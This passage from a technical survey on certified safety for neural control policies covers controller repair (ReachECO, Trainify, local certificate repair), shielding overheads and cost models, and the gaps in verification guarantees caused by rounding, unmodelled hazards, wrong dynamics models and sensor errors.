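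Constraints can conflict, for example when a policy cell in front of an obstacle contains two boxes, one from which the car has to steer left and another from which it has to steer right. ReachECO then moves back from the conflicting boxes and looks for a repair one step earlier, which might keep the car out of that cell. A constraint that starts at time 0 can't be moved back. ReachECO never discards such a constraint, but it can discard older constraints that start later and conflict with it. If a starting box has no safe continuation, or if the constraints at time 0 contradict each other, ReachECO returns UNKNOWN.

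After every repair, the forward analysis restarts from the earliest step that the change could affect, since a new action leads to new states that may have failures of their own. The loop ends when the analysis reaches a preset number of steps, or earlier if all boxes at one step lie within the boxes of the previous step. In the second case, the policy is safe for all time, because further steps can't lead outside those boxes.

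### Conditions for the guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about ReachECO. By the soundness theorem, if ReachECO returns a policy, no run from the starting boxes reaches an unsafe state within the verified number of steps. The theorem holds only if Tube and Post contain every movement the real system can make. Kresse and colleagues wrote these enclosures separately for each test task, so a mistake in one would invalidate the proof for that task.

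Termination requires finitely many cells, replacement actions and time steps, and a solver that finds a joint repair whenever one exists. Each new constraint excludes the policy that has just failed. With $m$ replacement actions and $n$ cells, there are at most $(m+1)^n$ policies to exclude, counting the original action as an extra option in each cell. The loop therefore ends, but this bound gives little indication of how long it takes.

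The completeness result guarantees that ReachECO will return a certified policy if some policy on the same grid passes the verifier's checks from every starting box and the search tries that policy's actions. An UNKNOWN result therefore doesn't prove that the system has no safe controller. The boxes may have been too large, the grid too coarse, or the right action missing from the search. Trying every possible action would rule out a missing action, but Kresse and colleagues call this "largely aspirational". Their searches try between 1 and 11 actions per state. None of the ReachECO runs they report ended in UNKNOWN.

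### Writing the repairs into the circuit

The controllers in these experiments are Differentiable Weightless Controllers (DWCs), which consist mainly of small lookup tables instead of neurons with numerical weights. Each table takes six bits and stores one output bit for each of the 64 possible inputs. Gradient descent can train a DWC like a neural network, and the finished controller is an exact digital circuit.

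A DWC begins by comparing each input with a series of thresholds. The resulting bits identify the policy cell, so a patch can reuse them. For each repaired cell $q$, the patch combines the relevant bits into a signal $g_q(x)$, which is 1 inside the cell and 0 outside. The signal selects a stored correction $\Delta_q$, and the circuit adds it to the controller's integer output:

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_q g_q(x)\,\Delta_q.$$

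Outside the repaired cells the correction is zero, so the controller's output is unchanged, bit for bit. The patch runs in parallel with the controller and, in the paper's design, adds no delay.

Kresse and colleagues compare the repaired controller to a "sparse, statically compiled shield". It is sparse because it overrides the policy in only some cells, and statically compiled because the replacement actions are fixed before deployment. In verification-guided shielding, the membership check determines only whether to consult a shield, while in a patched DWC it directly selects the stored correction. The patched system therefore doesn't need a separate shield or fallback controller at runtime.

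### Cruise control, docking and driving

In the adaptive cruise control task (ACC), a car must avoid hitting a car ahead that moves at constant speed. The state is the distance between them and their relative velocity. Each of five trained DWCs collided in 12% to 33% of its 1,000 test runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time from starting boxes that cover about 96% of the safe states in the chosen range. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because collisions carry a large penalty.

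For starting distances of up to 30 metres, with 11 candidate actions, the time for repair and verification depended heavily on what ReachECO knew about the losing set:

| Losing set | Average time |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe states | 163 s |
| Extended during the repair | 29 s |
| Partly computed in advance | 11 s |
| Known exactly | 3 s |

For starting distances of up to 100 metres, some searches had to cover at least 11 steps, which was infeasible with 11 actions unless the losing set was known. Kresse and colleagues then made full braking the only candidate action, and the repair took 19 seconds on average. This choice gives the repair knowledge about the task, since braking is always the safest response to a car ahead, although they present the repair as receiving only the unsafe set.

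They also compared ReachECO with methods that retrain the controller, again for distances of up to 100 metres. The last column shows the share of states in which the repaired controller chooses a different action:

| Method | Exact losing set given | Certified | Time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| ReachECO, braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
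| Retraining a DWC on its failures | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining a ReLU network on its failures | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| Fine-tuning a ReLU network with a safety reward | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

REASSURE, an existing method for patching ReLU networks, changed only 1.2% of actions. However, the network it patched was already safer than most of the DWCs, and the verifier couldn't process the patched version, so the result has no certificate.

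Docking2D is a larger problem, in which a spacecraft approaches a docking point and must fly more slowly the closer it gets. At 100 metres the limit is about 0.41 m/s. The analysis has to follow the spacecraft for more than 850 steps. In a 2025 verification competition, no entry certified the whole starting region of this benchmark, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger region. Their search tried one action per state, taken from a simple backup controller that flies towards the dock at 0.15 m/s. ReachECO certified all three trained controllers until docking:

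| Controller | Safe test runs before repair | Cells changed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 min |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 min |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 min |

The patch for the third controller changes fewer than 0.001% of the cells in its state space, but it nearly doubles the size of the circuit, adding about 6,400 lookup tables to the controller's roughly 6,900. A simpler patch that ignores which states are reachable would have needed at least 120,000 tables.

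The second controller passed verification without any changes, but its certificate covers only runs that start inside the certified region. The controller broke the speed limit in 4.4% of test runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock, and those failures all started outside that region.

In Car2D, a car has to drive around two obstacles to a goal. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 test runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of the 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. Most searches covered only one step ahead, but 88 needed two steps and seven needed three. The test runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller had rare failures there or the boxes were too large, in which case the repair changed safe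 actions only to make the proof succeed.

These systems have between two and four state variables, and the authors name higher-dimensional systems as the most important challenge. The grid also makes the method harder to use with existing controllers. Using ReachECO for Particle World, for example, would require training new agents on a grid. ReachECO only has to examine the cells the system can reach, but with eight inputs there could still be too many.

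### Retraining with smaller cells

ReachECO keeps the grid fixed and changes the actions, whereas the earlier *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) changes the grid and trains the policy again. It starts with a coarse grid and trains a neural network that receives the lower and upper bounds of the current cell instead of the exact state, so the network takes the same action throughout each cell. A model checker, a program that verifies systems with finitely many states, then examines the possible transitions between cells. If a property fails, the checker returns the cells where it fails as counterexamples. Trainify splits those cells, resumes training, and repeats the process until every property holds.

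One of the test tasks is Mountain Car, in which a car has to reach a hilltop at position 0.45. Suppose this property fails in the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. Trainify splits the cell in two at position 0.1 and leaves the velocity range whole, because position is the only variable in the property. Halving every dimension would produce $2^n$ new cells for a state with $n$ variables.

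A counterexample may be spurious, because the transitions between cells are over-approximated. Jin and colleagues split the cell without checking for this, which can add rounds of training.

The Trainify experiments covered six control tasks, with 16 combinations of network and property. With networks trained by Trainify, all 16 passed verification, and simulations found no violations. With conventionally trained networks, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved only 8 of the 16. It didn't support the property in six cases and returned "unknown" in two. Simulations of those two networks found 27 and 23 violations, so the "unknown" results weren't just due to conservative analysis. However, the comparison partly reflects the difference in verifiers, since the Trainify networks had one designed for their grid.

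Retraining can help the policy learn a better route to its goal, but it can also change actions that were already safe. ReachECO avoids this, but it can fail when two states in the same cell need different actions. Splitting that cell, as Trainify does, could resolve the conflict, so the two methods could complement each other.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A policy can also become unsafe because its environment changes. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a policy that already has a barrier certificate when a new obstacle appears. The certificate $B$ works like those in Zhu and colleagues' method but is a neural network instead of a polynomial. $B$ should be positive in every unsafe state, but it may be negative where the new obstacle is.

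Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere outside it. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 gets a box from 0 to 5. Inside the box, they try three repairs in order of increasing cost:

1. Keep the policy and change only the last layer of the certificate network.
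2. Adjust the policy as well, and recompute the last layer after each adjustment.
3. Train a new policy and certificate for the box.

The repair that needs the least computation changes only the weights of the certificate's last layer, which is linear. The earlier layers turn a state $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the certificate is $B(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$ with weights $w$. If the features and the policy stay fixed, all the conditions on $B$ are linear in $w$, so the method can use a linear program to search for suitable weights. To reuse the features of an earlier certificate, the method shifts and stretches the new box to match the region for which that certificate was made.

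The conditions have to hold at infinitely many states, but a linear program can check only finitely many. Lv and colleagues therefore check the conditions at grid points, with a safety margin. Suppose that every state lies within a distance $\eta$ of a grid point and that $B$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If $B \le -K\eta$ at each grid point, then $B \le 0$ at every state. The other conditions get similar margins. The program minimises the total amount by which the tightened conditions fail. If the minimum is zero, the repair has succeeded; otherwise, the second repair adjusts the policy to reduce it.

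A final check compares the two certificates wherever a run can enter or leave the box, to ensure that crossing the border can't take the system from a safe value to an unsafe one. As with the car's stopping distance, the size of the box matters because no repair inside it can help if a run can enter in a losing state. Repair failed on all four benchmarks when Lv and colleagues reduced the margin around the obstacle to 60% of its default width. Larger boxes often needed the more computationally demanding repairs.

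Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of the four benchmarks, and the method repaired all 20 cases. Changing the last layer was enough in 15. Three also needed a policy adjustment, and two needed local training. Retraining the whole policy and certificate succeeded in only 3 of the 20 cases within the two-hour limit. In those three, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average, with individual speedups from about 3.5 to 26. With all five obstacles added, the average reward was 16.2% lower than that of the original policy.

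### Is the comparison with shielding fair?

Lv and colleagues also compared their method with a shield over 200 runs. On B1, a small nonlinear control benchmark, the results with three new obstacles were:

| | Local repair | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 95.7 s | 573.2 s |
| Average reward | 54.59 | 51.30 |
| Successful runs | 100% | 97% |
| Interventions | – | 1,354 |

The 95.7 seconds are the sum of three one-time repairs, which took 67.9, 13.5 and 14.3 seconds. The 573.2 seconds are the time the shield spent on checks and interventions over all 200 runs, or about 2.9 seconds per run. Comparing these totals is reasonable if the obstacles stay in place, but the result depends on the number of runs. If the shield's time grows in proportion to the number of runs, repair takes less total time after 34 runs in this configuration and after about 180 in another benchmark, B2 with two obstacles.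 With 100 runs instead of 200, the shield would have taken less time than repair in 6 of the 12 configurations that Lv and colleagues report.

The result also depends on the shield Lv and colleagues used, dynamic model predictive shielding, which takes a lot of computation because it plans ahead while the system is running. They didn't test a shield with a faster check, such as Aegis's linear formula, or one that runs only in an uncertified region. Their result therefore doesn't show that local repair is faster than shielding in general, and they limit their conclusion to local changes that persist over many runs.

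The difference in reward depends less on these choices, because local repair had the higher average in all 12 configurations. On B1, part of the difference may come from the shield's six unsuccessful runs. Lv and colleagues don't say whether these ended in collisions or failed to reach the goal.

The comparison also leaves out the repair time, which ranged from 11 seconds to more than 15 minutes. A repair offers no protection until it is finished. A robot could use a shield until the new certificate passes, but Lv and colleagues didn't test this combination. The method also assumes that the system knows exactly where the obstacle is.

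## Offline verification cost and online overhead

Unlike repairing a policy or its certificate, which takes time only once, running a shield takes time at every step. Verification-guided shielding also takes time before deployment, because the builder spends hours mapping the unsafe regions. The deployed system then spends time on the membership check and on each consultation of the shield. Corsi and colleagues published timings for both the offline and online parts in June 2024.

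### Offline time

For the five Particle World agents, identified by their random seeds, the main offline steps took:

| Agent | Splitting | Formal verification | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 252 s | 1.44 h | 12 s |
| 66 | 239 s | 2.01 h | 14 s |
| 239 | 458 s | 2.17 h | 121 s |
| 251 | 451 s | 2.26 h | 139 s |
| 258 | 485 s | 2.23 h | 249 s |

Synthesizing the shield took another 2.69 seconds. Simplifying the logical formula, which the runtime tests didn't use, took 22 to 44 seconds. Formal verification therefore accounts for more than 90% of the total for every agent. Clustering time varies the most because it depends on how many unsafe boxes the earlier steps found.

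These steps ran on a cluster with 160 processors, and each verification query had one processor, 1 GB of memory and a three-hour limit. The whole verification step took less than three hours for every agent, so no query can have timed out. The flaw in the published pseudocode, which would leave a timed-out box on the safe list, therefore can't have affected these five maps.

Corsi and colleagues don't say whether the hours are elapsed time or total processor time. If they are elapsed time and all 160 processors were busy throughout, the slowest map took about 360 processor-hours, or 15 days on a single processor. The builder has to repeat the work after every retraining.

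### Time at each step

Corsi and colleagues measured the runtime overhead on an ordinary laptop, because robots usually carry limited hardware. The relative times below compare each run with a run of the same agent without a shield, so 40.0 means that the run took 40 times as long:

| Agent | Always-active shield | Actions changed | Guided shield | Active time of guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
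| 12 | 40.0 | 9.6% | 14.1 | 28.6% |
| 66 | 32.5 | 5.6% | 13.1 | 32.4% |
| 239 | 36.3 | 5.3% | 21.5 | 44.5% |
| 251 | 31.1 | 11.0% | 13.2 | 37.6% |
| 258 | 35.5 | 10.9% | 13.9 | 33.8% |

Consulting the shield only in the uncertified region cuts the running time by 41% to 65%. The agents are still 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield, and most consultations don't change the agent's action. If the agents behave similarly in both experiments, agent 12 consults the guided shield about three times per intervention and agent 239 about eight times.

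The results for Mapless Navigation vary much more between agents:

| Agent | Always-active shield | Guided shield | Active time of guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 61.7% |
| 225 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 53.1% |
| 239 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.1% |
| 243 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| 310 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.4% |

The paper reports a saving of 71.1% for agent 243. This would match a relative time of 1.3 rather than the printed 1.6, so either the saving or the printed time is probably a misprint.

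Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification for this task. Verification could only have moved boxes from the certified region to the uncertified one, so the active times of 1.3% to 3.4% are lower bounds for these maps after verification.

Both tasks use 1,000 formulas in the shield, yet the always-active shield slows Mapless Navigation far less than Particle World. Mapless Navigation's larger network may explain some of the difference, because the same shield adds a smaller multiple when each unshielded step takes longer. The shield itself may also be faster there, but Corsi and colleagues don't report absolute times, so the two effects can't be separated.

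### When the membership check pays for itself

A simple cost model helps to explain these results. Let an unshielded step take one unit of time, and let $c$ be the additional time for consulting the shield. With an always-active shield, each step takes $1 + c$. With verification-guided shielding, every step includes a membership check that takes $m$, but only a fraction $p$ of steps include a consultation. The average time per step is then

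$$1 + m + p \cdot c.$$

The guided version is faster if this is less than $1 + c$, which simplifies to

$$m < (1 - p)\,c.$$

In other words, the check has to take less time than the consultations it avoids.

For agent 12, the always-active shield gives $c = 40.0 - 1 = 39$, and the active time gives $p = 0.286$. The guided run took 14.1 units, so

$$m \approx 14.1 - 1 - 0.286 \cdot 39 \approx 1.9.$$

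The condition requires $m$ to be below $0.714 \cdot 39 \approx 27.8$, so it holds by a wide margin. The shield accounts for about 11.2 of the 14.1 units, the membership check for 1.9 and the policy for 1.

This is arithmetic on published averages, not a measurement of the check. It also ignores differences in episode length, which Corsi and colleagues give as one reason the savings aren't proportional to the active time. $m$ would be about 0.7 if the guided episodes were 10% longer than the others, and about 3.5 if they were 10% shorter. The same calculation gives 0.9 for agent 251 and 4.8 for agent 239, and differences in episode length may explain part of that spread.

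For agent 243 in Mapless Navigation, the same calculation gives about 0.05 units for the shield and 0.55 for the check. A faster check could therefore remove most of the remaining overhead, while shrinking the uncertified region further would remove almost none.

Corsi and colleagues state that the number of formulas in the shield affects the absolute overhead but not the relative gain. Under the cost model, the relative gain is

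$$\frac{(1-p)\,c - m}{1 + c},$$

which depends on $c$. Suppose that the shield's time is proportional to its number of formulas. With 100 formulas instead of 1,000, agent 12's gain would fall from 65% to less than 20%, and with about 70 formulas it would disappear. The statement is therefore a good approximation only when the shield is much slower than the membership check. A shield like Aegis, which compares two commands using a short linear formula, leaves the guided version little time to save.

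### How detailed the map should be

A finer map reduces $p$ because fewer safe inputs remain in the uncertified region. The one-dimensional policy, which is unsafe at distances below 0.2, shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. Suppose that the agent visits all distances equally often and that $c = 39$:

| Verification queries | Uncertified interval | Active time $p$ | Shield time $p \cdot c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
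| 3 | [0, 0.5] | 50% | 19.5 |
| 5 | [0, 0.25] | 25% | 9.8 |
| 11 | [0, 0.21875] | 21.9% | 8.5 |
| 13 | [0, 0.203125] | 20.3% | 7.9 |

Going from three queries to five reduces online overhead by almost 10 units per step, while the next eight queries together reduce it by less than 2. Even a perfect map would leave 7.8 units of overhead, since the shield has to run wherever the policy is unsafe.

The intervention rate sets the corresponding limit for a real agent. Agent 12's shield changed 9.6% of actions, so no sound map could have reduced its active time below 9.6% on those runs. With the same membership check, a perfect map would have reduced its relative time from the measured 14.1 to about 6.6.

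In this example, $m$ stays the same because the uncertified region is always a single interval. With eight inputs, another round of halving could in the worst case increase the list from 60,000 boxes to about 7.7 million, and searching it one box at a time would take 128 times as long. With a balanced decision tree, the search would go from about 16 comparisons to about 23. How much finer splitting slows the check therefore depends largely on how the system stores the map, but offline verification takes longer either way.

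Clustering has the opposite effect, reducing $m$ but raising $p$. When $c = 39$, each additional percentage point of active time adds 0.39 units of overhead, so a merge has to save at least that much in the membership check. When $c = 3.5$, as for agent 243, each point adds only 0.035 units, and a much coarser map can be worthwhile.

The volume of the uncertified region is a poor guide to $p$. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an indoor navigation task had a smaller certified volume than an outdoor one, but its shield overrode fewer actions. How often a shield intervenes depends on how much time the policy spends in the uncertified region and how often it proposes unsafe actions there.

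A builder could save verification time by recording which uncertified boxes the agent visits in test runs and splitting only those. The map would remain sound because every box without a proof would stay uncertified. Because the Mapless Navigation agents differ so much, it may also be worth mapping several equally good policies and deploying the one with the lowest $p$.

### The slowest step

Verification-guided shielding reduces the average time per step but not the time of the slowest step. In the uncertified region, the system runs the policy, the membership check and the shield. For agent 12, this takes about $1 + 1.9 + 39 = 41.9$ units, slightly more than the 40 units of a step with the always-active shield. Running the check while the network computes its action removes part of the difference.

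If an unshielded step takes 0.1 ms, the guided system takes 0.29 ms per step in the certified region, 4.19 ms in the uncertified region, and 1.41 ms on average. A control loop that runs 500 times per second allows 2 ms per step. The average is within this limit, but every step in the uncertified region exceeds it by more than 2 ms.

A loop that runs 200 times per second has 5 ms per step, which is enough for even the always-active shield. The guided version therefore saves processor time and energy but doesn't make a faster control loop possible.

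The slow steps also tend to come one after another. If a robot approaches a wall and enters the uncertified region, it may stay there for many steps, so time saved on earlier steps doesn't help. A late action is most likely to cause harm in that region.

Even 41.9 units isn't an upper limit, because $c$ is an average and a solver may take much longer on some inputs. Corsi and colleagues report no maximum times. A designer who needs a guarantee could set a time limit for the shield and, if it expires, have the agent take a simple action known to be safe. Staying put would work in Particle World, but a car at high speed would need a verified fallback controller ready to take over.

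### Proving a formula that runs quickly

Another way to shorten the slowest step is to do more of the reasoning offline, so that the runtime check only evaluates a formula. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine discrete control decisions with continuous motion.

In their simplest example, a train has to stop before a point $e$ on the track. At least once every $T$ seconds, the controller chooses between braking at a rate $B$ and accelerating at a rate $A$. Braking is always allowed. At position $x$ and speed $v$, accelerating is allowed only if

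$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for $T$ seconds. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s, with $A = B = 1$ m/s² and $T = 1$ second, the train may accelerate only if at least 241 metres of track remain.

If a slower control loop raises $T$ to 2 seconds, the distance required by the formula grows to 284 metres. A shield that needs more time per step therefore has to be more cautious, even if its decisions are otherwise the same.

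A designer proves offline that these rules keep the train safe, for example with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic. The proof covers every sequence of permitted actions, so it holds however the network chooses among them. Retraining the network therefore requires no new proof, whereas a verification-guided shield would need a new map.

The proof can also leave some properties of the system open. Suppose that a commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield uses a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$, which guarantee a braking rate of at least

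$$\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}.$$

With $B = 1$, $\underline{\theta} = 0.7$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.2$, this rate is 0.5 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s takes up to 400 metres. If measurements later improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.8 m/s² and the maximum stopping distance falls to 250 metres. The shield only has to insert the new numbers, because the proof covers all valid bounds. The designer must also prove that better bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

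The measurements are noisy, so the system has to allow for errors. If $n$ independent measurements of the same quantity have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average needs a safety margin of

$$\frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong and $z_\varepsilon$ is the matching value of the normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and a probability of one in a million, the margin is 0.48 with one measurement and 0.048 with 100. Each such estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. When the budget runs out, the bounds stay as they are and the shield keeps working.

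A learned component can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it can't access the measured values. Otherwise, it could select only the measurements that happen to justify risky actions.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, including trains on tracks with unknown slopes and an aircraft avoiding another aircraft. None of the shielded agents crashed during training or testing. On irregular tracks with accurate sensors, the train with the adaptive shield earned an average reward of 9.1, compared with 5.8 when the bounds stayed fixed. Without a shield, it earned 10.0 but crashed about 103 times during training.

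The shield's overhead during training never exceeded 15%. Updating the bounds takes time proportional to the number of measurements that the system combines, and the safety check evaluates a formula no larger than the shield's specification. The running time of both steps is more predictable than that of a solver call. The 15% isn't directly comparable with the overheads in Particle World because training time also includes updating the networks. The same shield could add a larger percentage to the running time of a deployed policy that no longer learns.

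The offline effort is mostly human work. The four tasks produced 32 statements to prove, 27 of which needed little or no human help. An experienced KeYmaera X user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. These figures exclude the time needed to write the model and find a suitable invariant, which takes expertise that many robotics teams lack. Verification-guided shielding also requires a formal safety property, but most of the remaining work is automated.

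### Shields that accept a small risk

A shield can take more time per step when its rule limits the probability of failure rather than ruling it out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies such shields for Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A classical shield for such a system may block almost every action, since many useful actions carry some tiny risk.

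Allowing a limited risk makes the decision harder. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and the total probability of failure must not exceed 50%. In each room, the agent can choose a safe action or one that certainly fails. Choosing the failing action in only one room meets the limit, but choosing it in both doesn't. Each run reaches only one room, so the shield needs a rule, fixed in advance, for where to allow the failing action.

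Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then add choices from recorded runs one at a time, as long as the worst policy the shield allows still meets the safety limit. The online version adds them between episodes. Updating the shield during an episode could allow an unsafe policy, because the shield might accept the failing action in whichever room the agent enters.

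The following results compare the classical shield with the online version for an agent that ignores safety, with a permitted failure probability of 20%. The times include the simulator:

| Task | States | Time per action, classical / online | Actions allowed, classical / online | Added memory, classical / online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 0.37 / 0.77 ms | 2% / 94% | 4.5 / 72 MB |
| Power management | 797 | 0.35 / 0.65 ms | 77% / 87% | 1.2 / 362 MB |
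| Small drone task | 1,859 | 0.38 / 1.47 ms | 21% / 54% | 1.7 / 432 MB |
| Large drone task | 87,000 | 0.46 / 1.11 ms | 16% / 73% | 10.5 / 99 MB |

For the corridor, another table in the paper gives about 1,800 actions per second for the online shield, which is 0.56 ms per action instead of 0.77 ms. The two tables otherwise agree closely.

The online shield's additional time is modest compared with the gain in permissiveness. In the small drone task, the online shield takes about 1.1 ms longer per action and allows more than twice as many of the agent's actions. The large drone task has far more states, but its online shield is faster and uses less memory than the small task's. The number of stored choices seems to affect time and memory more than the size of the model does.

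Longer episodes slow the online shield because it must track longer histories. In the small drone task, it handled about 2,200 actions per second in episodes of 10 steps but 300 in episodes of 200 steps, or about 3.3 ms per action. These averages include the updates between episodes, which a robot could run while idle, so the shield may take less time within a control step than the table suggests. However, Heck and colleagues don't report the time of the slowest query, which determines whether the shield can meet a deadline.

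## What the safety guarantee covers

In return for its offline and online costs, verification-guided shielding guarantees that every action the system executes obeys the safety property. Let $C$ be the certified region, $U$ the uncertified region, $\pi$ the policy and $\zeta$ the shield, and let $\varphi(x, a)$ mean that action $a$ obeys the property at input $x$. The guarantee combines two statements:

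$$x \in C \Rightarrow \varphi(x, \pi(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad x \in U \Rightarrow \varphi(x, \zeta(\pi(x), x)).$$

The verifier proves the statement about $C$ box by box. The statement about $U$ follows from how the shield is built, provided a safe action exists at every input in $U$. Every input lies in $C$ or $U$, so the executed action always satisfies the property.

This argument is correct, but it applies only to the network the verifier analysed, the property the designer wrote and the model of the world behind that property. A robot can still crash if any of these differs from reality.

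### Inputs outside the map

The map for Particle World covers inputs between 0 and 1. If a faulty sensor reports 1.2, the membership check doesn't find the input in the list of uncertified boxes and skips the shield, although no proof covers this input. A failed sensor may also deliver NaN ("not a number"). Comparing NaN with a box's bounds always returns false, so the check won't find it in any box either. The system should therefore consult the shield, or switch to a fallback controller, whenever an input lies outside the verified range.

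### Rounding errors

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In exact arithmetic, $(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53}$ equals 1, but in standard double-precision arithmetic it equals 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. Calculating $(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1$ instead gives 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose outputs depend on the order and precision of the deployed machine's arithmetic. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Some verification methods correctly bound the output a network would have under exact arithmetic, but don't bound the rounded output of the deployed network.

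The researchers designed these networks to deceive, so the result matters most for a policy from an untrusted supplier. In an ordinary policy, rounding should change the decision only when two outputs are nearly equal or the step is nearly as long as the free space. The margin in Corsi and colleagues' queries makes these cases more concerning because it lets a box pass even if the wrong action wins narrowly. A cautious query would reverse the margin and report a violation even when the wrong action narrowly loses.

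*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. The lookup-table controllers that Kresse and colleagues repair have a similar advantage because they are exact digital circuits.

### Hazards the property leaves out

In Mapless Navigation, the robot measures distance along seven rays, 30° apart. An obstacle can stand between two neighbouring rays without affecting either reading. At a distance of 1 metre, a round post up to 0.52 metres thick fits in this gap. The robot can drive into the post while meeting every stated requirement, and neither the verifier nor the shield will report a problem. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this and guarantee only that the robot meets the stated requirements.

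The rules also have gaps where the sensors do detect something. One of them forbids certain left turns when

$$X[1] - 0.17 < Y[0] \cdot 0.015 \quad\text{and}\quad Y[1] < -0.2,$$

where $X[1]$ is a distance reading on the left, $Y[0]$ the forward speed and $Y[1]$ the turning output. With an obstacle at 0.17 and a forward speed of 0.5, an output of −0.21 is a violation but −0.19 isn't. None of the five rules uses the two outermost readings.

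A similar gap appears in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, a June 2026 paper by Corsi, Kim and Fox. Their indoor robot has 11 rays, and one rule forbids driving forward when rays 5, 6 and 7 read between 0 and 0.2 metres. Read literally, the rule applies only if all three readings are that low. A thin post 0.1 metres straight ahead might affect only ray 6, and the rule would still allow the robot to drive forward.

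Adding rules or sensors can close particular gaps, but a verifier can't find a missing rule because it searches only for violations of the rules it receives. Properties that cover only a single step also miss collisions that become unavoidable several steps before they happen.

### A wrong dynamics model

Particle World's property contains the constant 0.055, which converts an output into the length of a step. Suppose the floor is slippery and every step is 10% longer than the model predicts. An output of 0.8 then moves the agent by 0.0484 instead of 0.044, and the agent hits a wall 0.046 away. The shield wouldn't prevent this collision even if it were consulted at every step, because it uses the same constant as the verifier. To cover the slippery floor, the designer would have to put a larger constant, such as 0.0605, into both the verification query and the shield, but this would enlarge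 the uncertified region and make the shield more restrictive.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics a strong assumption, though most shielding methods make it. An alternative is to learn the dynamics from data, but a single best estimate can be too optimistic. Suppose an action fails in 5% of cases and the designer accepts at most 3%. In 100 trials, the chance of seeing two or fewer failures is 12%. The estimated failure rate is then 2% or lower, and the shield allows the action.

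*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimate with a set of probabilities that contains the true one with a stated confidence. After two failures in 100 trials, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The shield uses the worst value in the set, so it would block the action. With 200 failures in 10,000 trials, the interval would narrow to about 1.7% to 2.3%, and the shield would allow the action.

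For longer runs, the shield keeps a budget, the probability of failure it can still permit. After each action, it assigns a new budget to every state that could come next. The average of these budgets under the worst-case probabilities must not exceed the current budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this rule allows exactly the policies that are safe for the learned model. On the real system, the limit holds with the same confidence as the learned sets, as long as the data came from the same dynamics.

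Learned models with built-in uncertainty estimates need a similar condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) proves its shield safe assuming that, with high probability, prediction errors stay within a certain multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty. An overconfident model would break this assumption.

Learned models can work well in experiments. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its model while the agent trains. In most test environments, the agent committed about as many violations with this shield as with one that used the true model.

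### Sensor error and conformal shielding

The soundness argument also assumes that the input describes the robot's real situation. The physical robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* runs software that assigns a reading of 3.0 metres, the maximum range, to any lidar ray without a valid measurement. An obstacle that doesn't reflect the beam back can therefore look like open space. The paper argues that moving to hardware requires no new verification as long as the readings stay within the verified range. That is correct for the proof about the network, but a false reading of 3.0 is within that range even when the obstacle is 0.1 metres away. Treating a missing measurement as 0 would be safer, though the robot would often stop unnecessarily.

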